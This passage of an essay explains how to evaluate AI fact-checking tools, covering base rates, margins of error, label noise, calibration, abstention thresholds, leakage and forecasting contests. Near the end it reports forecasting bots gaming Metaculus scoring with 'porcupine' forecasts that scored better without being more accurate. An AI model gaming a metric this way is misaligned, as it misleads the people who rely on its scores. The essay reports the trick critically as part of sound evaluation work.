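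| Claims | 10,000 posts a day, of which about 2% are false | Whatever readers send in, of which about half is false |
| Allowed evidence and cut-off date | Anything online when the post appeared, including earlier fact-checks | Anything online when the reader asked, including fact-checks, with separate scores for claims that nobody has checked |
| Meaning of the verdict | A flag means "worth a look", and only staff see it | "False" means that the evidence available that day shows the claim to be wrong |
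| Cost of each error | A false alarm wastes 30 seconds. Missing a false post is as bad as 20 false alarms | A wrong verdict in either direction cancels out 19 right ones |
| When to abstain | Never, because a doubtful post can go lower on the list | When the tool is less than 95% sure. It then shows what it found and what is missing |
| Accuracy needed before a trial | Flags at least 80% of false posts, and staff can look at all the flags in ten hours | At most 5% of verdicts are wrong, and at least 70% of questions get one |
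| Outcome measured | False claims that staff find in a day, compared with their usual method | How well readers judge the claims a day later, compared with readers who used only a search engine |

Both tools may use published fact-checks, because testing without them would underestimate what the tools can do for real users. The reader tool's separate scores show how well it performs when there is no published fact-check to copy.

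The cut-off date matters because the right verdict can change while the claim stays the same, as it did for the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 4,392 claims about news events. When the evidence had to date from at least three days before the event, the right answer was "ambiguous" for 3,698 claims. When it could date from up to three days after, the number was 1,489, so the right answer changed for at least half of the claims. A language model wrote the claims, a third of which were ambiguous by design, so the proportions in real news will differ.

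### One system under both definitions

Suppose a checker labels every post true or false and is right 90% of the time on both kinds. Of the newsroom's 10,000 posts, 200 are false:

- The checker flags 180 of the 200 false posts (0.9 × 200).
- It also flags 980 of the 9,800 true ones (0.1 × 9,800).
- That makes 1,160 flags, of which 180 (15.5%) are right.

This is good enough for the newsroom. Staff can look at all 1,160 posts, which include 90% of the false ones, in 9.7 hours. Without the tool, they could look at 1,200 posts in ten hours and would come across only about 24 false ones if they chose at random. Experienced staff choose better than that, so the definition compares the tool with their usual method.

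The same checker fails as a tool for readers. If readers send in 5,000 true and 5,000 false claims, it gives 1,000 wrong answers, an error rate of 10%. It can't lower that rate by abstaining, because it outputs only "true" or "false" and doesn't indicate which answers are doubtful.

What a "false" verdict is worth depends heavily on the base rate, the share of claims that are false to begin with:

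| False claims among 10,000 | Claims the checker calls false | Share of those that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,160 | 15.5% |
| 10% | 1,800 | 50% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 90% |
| 99.7% | 8,976 | over 99.9% |

The last row is plausible. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) found in *VeriTaS* that only about 0.3% of the published fact-checks they processed concerned claims that were both true and not misleading. They balanced their test by having language models rewrite false claims as true ones. The resulting half-and-half mix is close to what the reader tool would receive, but very different from the newsroom's posts.

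### How many claims a test needs

A score from a sample of claims has a margin of error. For an accuracy p measured on n claims, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a system scores 70% accuracy on 500 claims, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 4 percentage points either way. The true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 66% or as high as 74%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 8,100 claims.

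Many published differences are smaller than this. On the 154 claims that He and colleagues considered new to all their models, the most accurate model got 63.6% right and the next got 62.3%. The gap is two claims, and each score has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points.

When two systems check the same claims, it is better to compare them by counting the claims that only one of them gets right. Suppose there are 60 such claims out of 500, and system A is right on 35 of them and system B on 25. A leads by ten claims, or two percentage points. The 95% margin of error on that lead is about 1.96 × √60, or 15 claims, so B could still be the better system.

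The newsroom test needs far more than 500 posts. A random sample of 500 would contain only about ten false ones, and if the tool flagged nine of them, its true detection rate could be from about 60% to 98%. Checking only the posts that the tool flags would take less work, but it would not reveal the false posts that the tool misses.

Wrong labels make real differences look smaller. If 10% of true-or-false labels are wrong at random, a perfect system scores 90%. A system with a true accuracy of a gets credit for a right answer on 90% of the claims and for a wrong answer on the other 10%:

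measured accuracy = 0.9 × a + 0.1 × (1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8 × a

If claims are labelled true or false and 10% of the labels are wrong at random, systems with true accuracies of 80% and 85% will score 74% and 78%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, and detecting it takes roughly 1.6 times as many claims. Vague claims also shrink the gap. If a quarter of the claims are so vague that systems can only guess, a five-point gap on the rest becomes 3.75 points overall.

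This calculation assumes that the systems' errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels. A system that has learned an archive's mistakes could score above 90% by repeating them.

### Calibration and the cost of errors

The reader tool needs to identify when its verdict has a 95% chance of being right. This requires calibration, which means that the probabilities it states match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely to be true should be true.

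The Brier score measures the quality of such probabilities. For each claim, subtract the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false) from the stated probability and square the result. The score is the average over all claims, and lower is better. Here are three invented systems on five claims:

| Claim | Outcome | Cautious system | Overconfident system | Always 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
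| B | True | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| C | True | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| D | False | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| E | False | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.102** | **0.181** | **0.240** |

The cautious system's score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.102. Both systems get only claim D wrong, so they have the same accuracy, but the overconfident system's penalty on that claim is 0.90, compared with 0.36 for the cautious one.

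The last column is perfectly calibrated, because three of the five claims are true, but it doesn't help distinguish the true claims from the false ones. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) makes the same point about models that always state their average accuracy. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to make this distinction, so *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns against attributing an improvement in the score to calibration alone. Researchers should therefore also group the answers by stated probability and compare each group with the outcomes. This takes a lot of data, since even 100 answers at 80% leave a margin of error of eight percentage points.

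If a system's probabilities are calibrated, the penalties in the task definition determine what it should do. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t / (1 − t), where t is the confidence required for an answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 9 at 90% and 19 at the reader tool's 95%. For the newsroom, missing a false post is as bad as 20 false alarms, so staff should look at any post whose probability of being false is above 1/21, or about 5%.

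So one calibrated system could serve both uses, with a different threshold for each. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends stating the threshold in a test's instructions, to make clear when answering "I don't know" is better than guessing. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that a single model, trained to follow any threshold given in the prompt, was more accurate on the questions it answered when the threshold was higher.

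A tool that may abstain could meet any error limit by answering only easy questions, so the reader definition requires verdicts on at least 70% of all questions. In one comparison in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), the share of questions left unanswered ranged from 0.9% to 75.3%, so accuracy on the answered questions means little without the share left unanswered.

Yang (2026) reports in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* that the system answered 89 of 95 claims and got 87 of those right (97.8%). Five of the six claims it left open had evidence from its lowest category of sources, which suggests it abstained for good reasons. The system appears to meet the reader tool's requirements, but with only two errors in 89 answers, its true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%.

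### Testing on claims that nobody has checked yet

The safest way to prevent copied or memorised verdicts is to test a system on claims made after it is finished:

1. Fix the model, the prompts and the search tools, and keep a copy.
2. Collect new claims by a rule written in advance, before anyone publishes a fact-check of them.
3. Record each answer, its probability, the time, and every page that the system read.
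4. Have fact-checkers settle the verdicts later without seeing the answers.
5. Score all the claims, including those that remain unsettled, by rules written in advance.

Forecasting contests already work in much this way. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, none with a known answer when the systems submit their forecasts. Results therefore take time, and a system waits 50 days for a place in the main ranking, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts used for comparison also go out of date. In July 2026 the institute was still using forecasts made in 2024 by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in such contests.

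Metaculus had people and bots forecast in the same months. Its contest from January to April 2026, which Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analyses, has several features that fact-checking researchers could copy:

- **Hidden answers.** Bots could not see the forecasts of the ten professionals, so they could not copy them.
- **Separate questions for selection.** Metaculus chose the ten best bots on one set of questions and compared them with the professionals on another 99. Using the same questions for both would have favoured bots that had been lucky.
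- **Fixed comparison systems.** Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own, which used the same prompt and did not change during the season. Other entrants could update theirs, so their results describe a developer's work over four months rather than one system.

Even a contest of this size left much undecided. The organisers cancelled 30 of the 327 questions, and the scores of the top ten bots were too close to separate them. The professionals beat the bots by 1.25 points per question, but the margin of error was 3.6 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of only 0.26 points in the next season. Metaculus learned more from comparisons that changed one thing. In eight pairs of its own bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, the version with more reasoning won every time. If the pairs were fully independent, chance alone would produce that result about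 once in 256 tries, but they all answered the same questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the questions in Metaculus's contests are short-term, which limits what the contests can show. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection applies to fact-checking too. Claims that experts can settle within three months are probably easier than average. A test limited to those claims would leave out cases like the laboratory theory, where for a long time the right answer was that nobody knew. The scoring rules should therefore give credit for "not enough information" when a claim is still unsettled at the end of the three months.

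Fact-checking also relies on people to judge matters such as whether a politician's claim was misleading, and they may disagree. Most forecasting contests avoid this difficulty. For example, an official figure can settle a question about next month's petrol price. Lu and Setiawan add that good evidence may often not exist yet when a false claim spreads. If so, even a perfect system would have to abstain on many new claims.

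Testing a system on old claims with filtered evidence is quicker than waiting for new claims, but later information that leaks through the filter can make the result unreliable. El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 forecasting questions. When they gave it only pages without later information, its Brier score was 0.242 (lower is better, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25). With pages that contained strong leaks, its score improved to 0.108, although the model was no better at forecasting.

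Better filters reduce leaks. In *OracleProto* (2026), only 137 of 10,000 search results that passed the filter (1.37%) contained later facts. If leaks are spread evenly, the chance of reading at least one is 7% for a system that reads five results and 50% for an agent that reads 50.

### The case against tight definitions

A precise definition may still set the wrong goal. The newsroom definition counts every false post equally, so a tool could do well by catching hundreds of trivial errors while missing a minister's false figure for the NHS waiting list. Staff would then find more false claims without helping the public much. The newsroom could fix this by giving more weight to claims that reach more people. A benchmark without a stated use has the same problem, though it is harder to notice, because plain accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad. Stating how serious each kind of error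 is would at least let others object to the weighting.

Developers may also tune their systems to the test, and using new claims does not fully prevent this. Some Metaculus questions asked for whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, but accepted forecasts on a continuous scale. Some bot makers put all their probability on the whole numbers. These "porcupine" forecasts scored better without being more accurate, and people could hardly do the same because they had to enter their forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus converted such questions to a format that removed the advantage. Organisers of fact-checking tests would also have to read the answers as well as the scores, and change the rules when they find a trick. The final outcome in each definition is harder to fake, because it depends on what staff find or what readers believe.

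The most serious objection is that narrow tests miss general ability. Rothermel and colleagues used claims from early 2026 to compare Claude Opus 4.6, given a simple search tool, with DEFAME, a specialised fact-checking system running on the same model. They scored verdicts on a scale from −1 (false or misleading) to 1 (sound), with 0 for not enough information, and averaged the squared errors. Reversing a verdict of 1 or −1 gives a squared error of 4, while answering 0 instead gives 1. Claude with the search tool had an average error of 0.183, compared with 0.282 for DEFAME. Waiting for the next general model might therefore have produced better results than spending a year improving a narrow system.

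But the ranking depends on the use, as the errors for each kind of claim show:

| System, both using Claude Opus 4.6 | Sound claims | False or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| General model with search | 0.161 | 0.202 |
| DEFAME | 0.440 | 0.123 |

DEFAME did better on false claims and much worse on sound ones. If f is the share of false or misleading claims, the two systems have equal errors when

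0.161 × (1 − f) + 0.202 × f = 0.440 × (1 − f) + 0.123 × f

which gives f = 0.78. The general model is better for readers, who send in about as many true claims as false ones. DEFAME would be better for a desk that receives only posts its editors already suspect, provided that more than 78% of them are false. These figures come from single runs on 1,000 claims, so the crossing point is approximate.

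Developers can enter any system in a tightly defined test, including the newest general model. Newsrooms don't each have to collect their own claims. If researchers publish each system's probability for every claim along with the eventual verdict, anyone can recalculate the results for their own mix of claims and for how much each kind of error matters to them.
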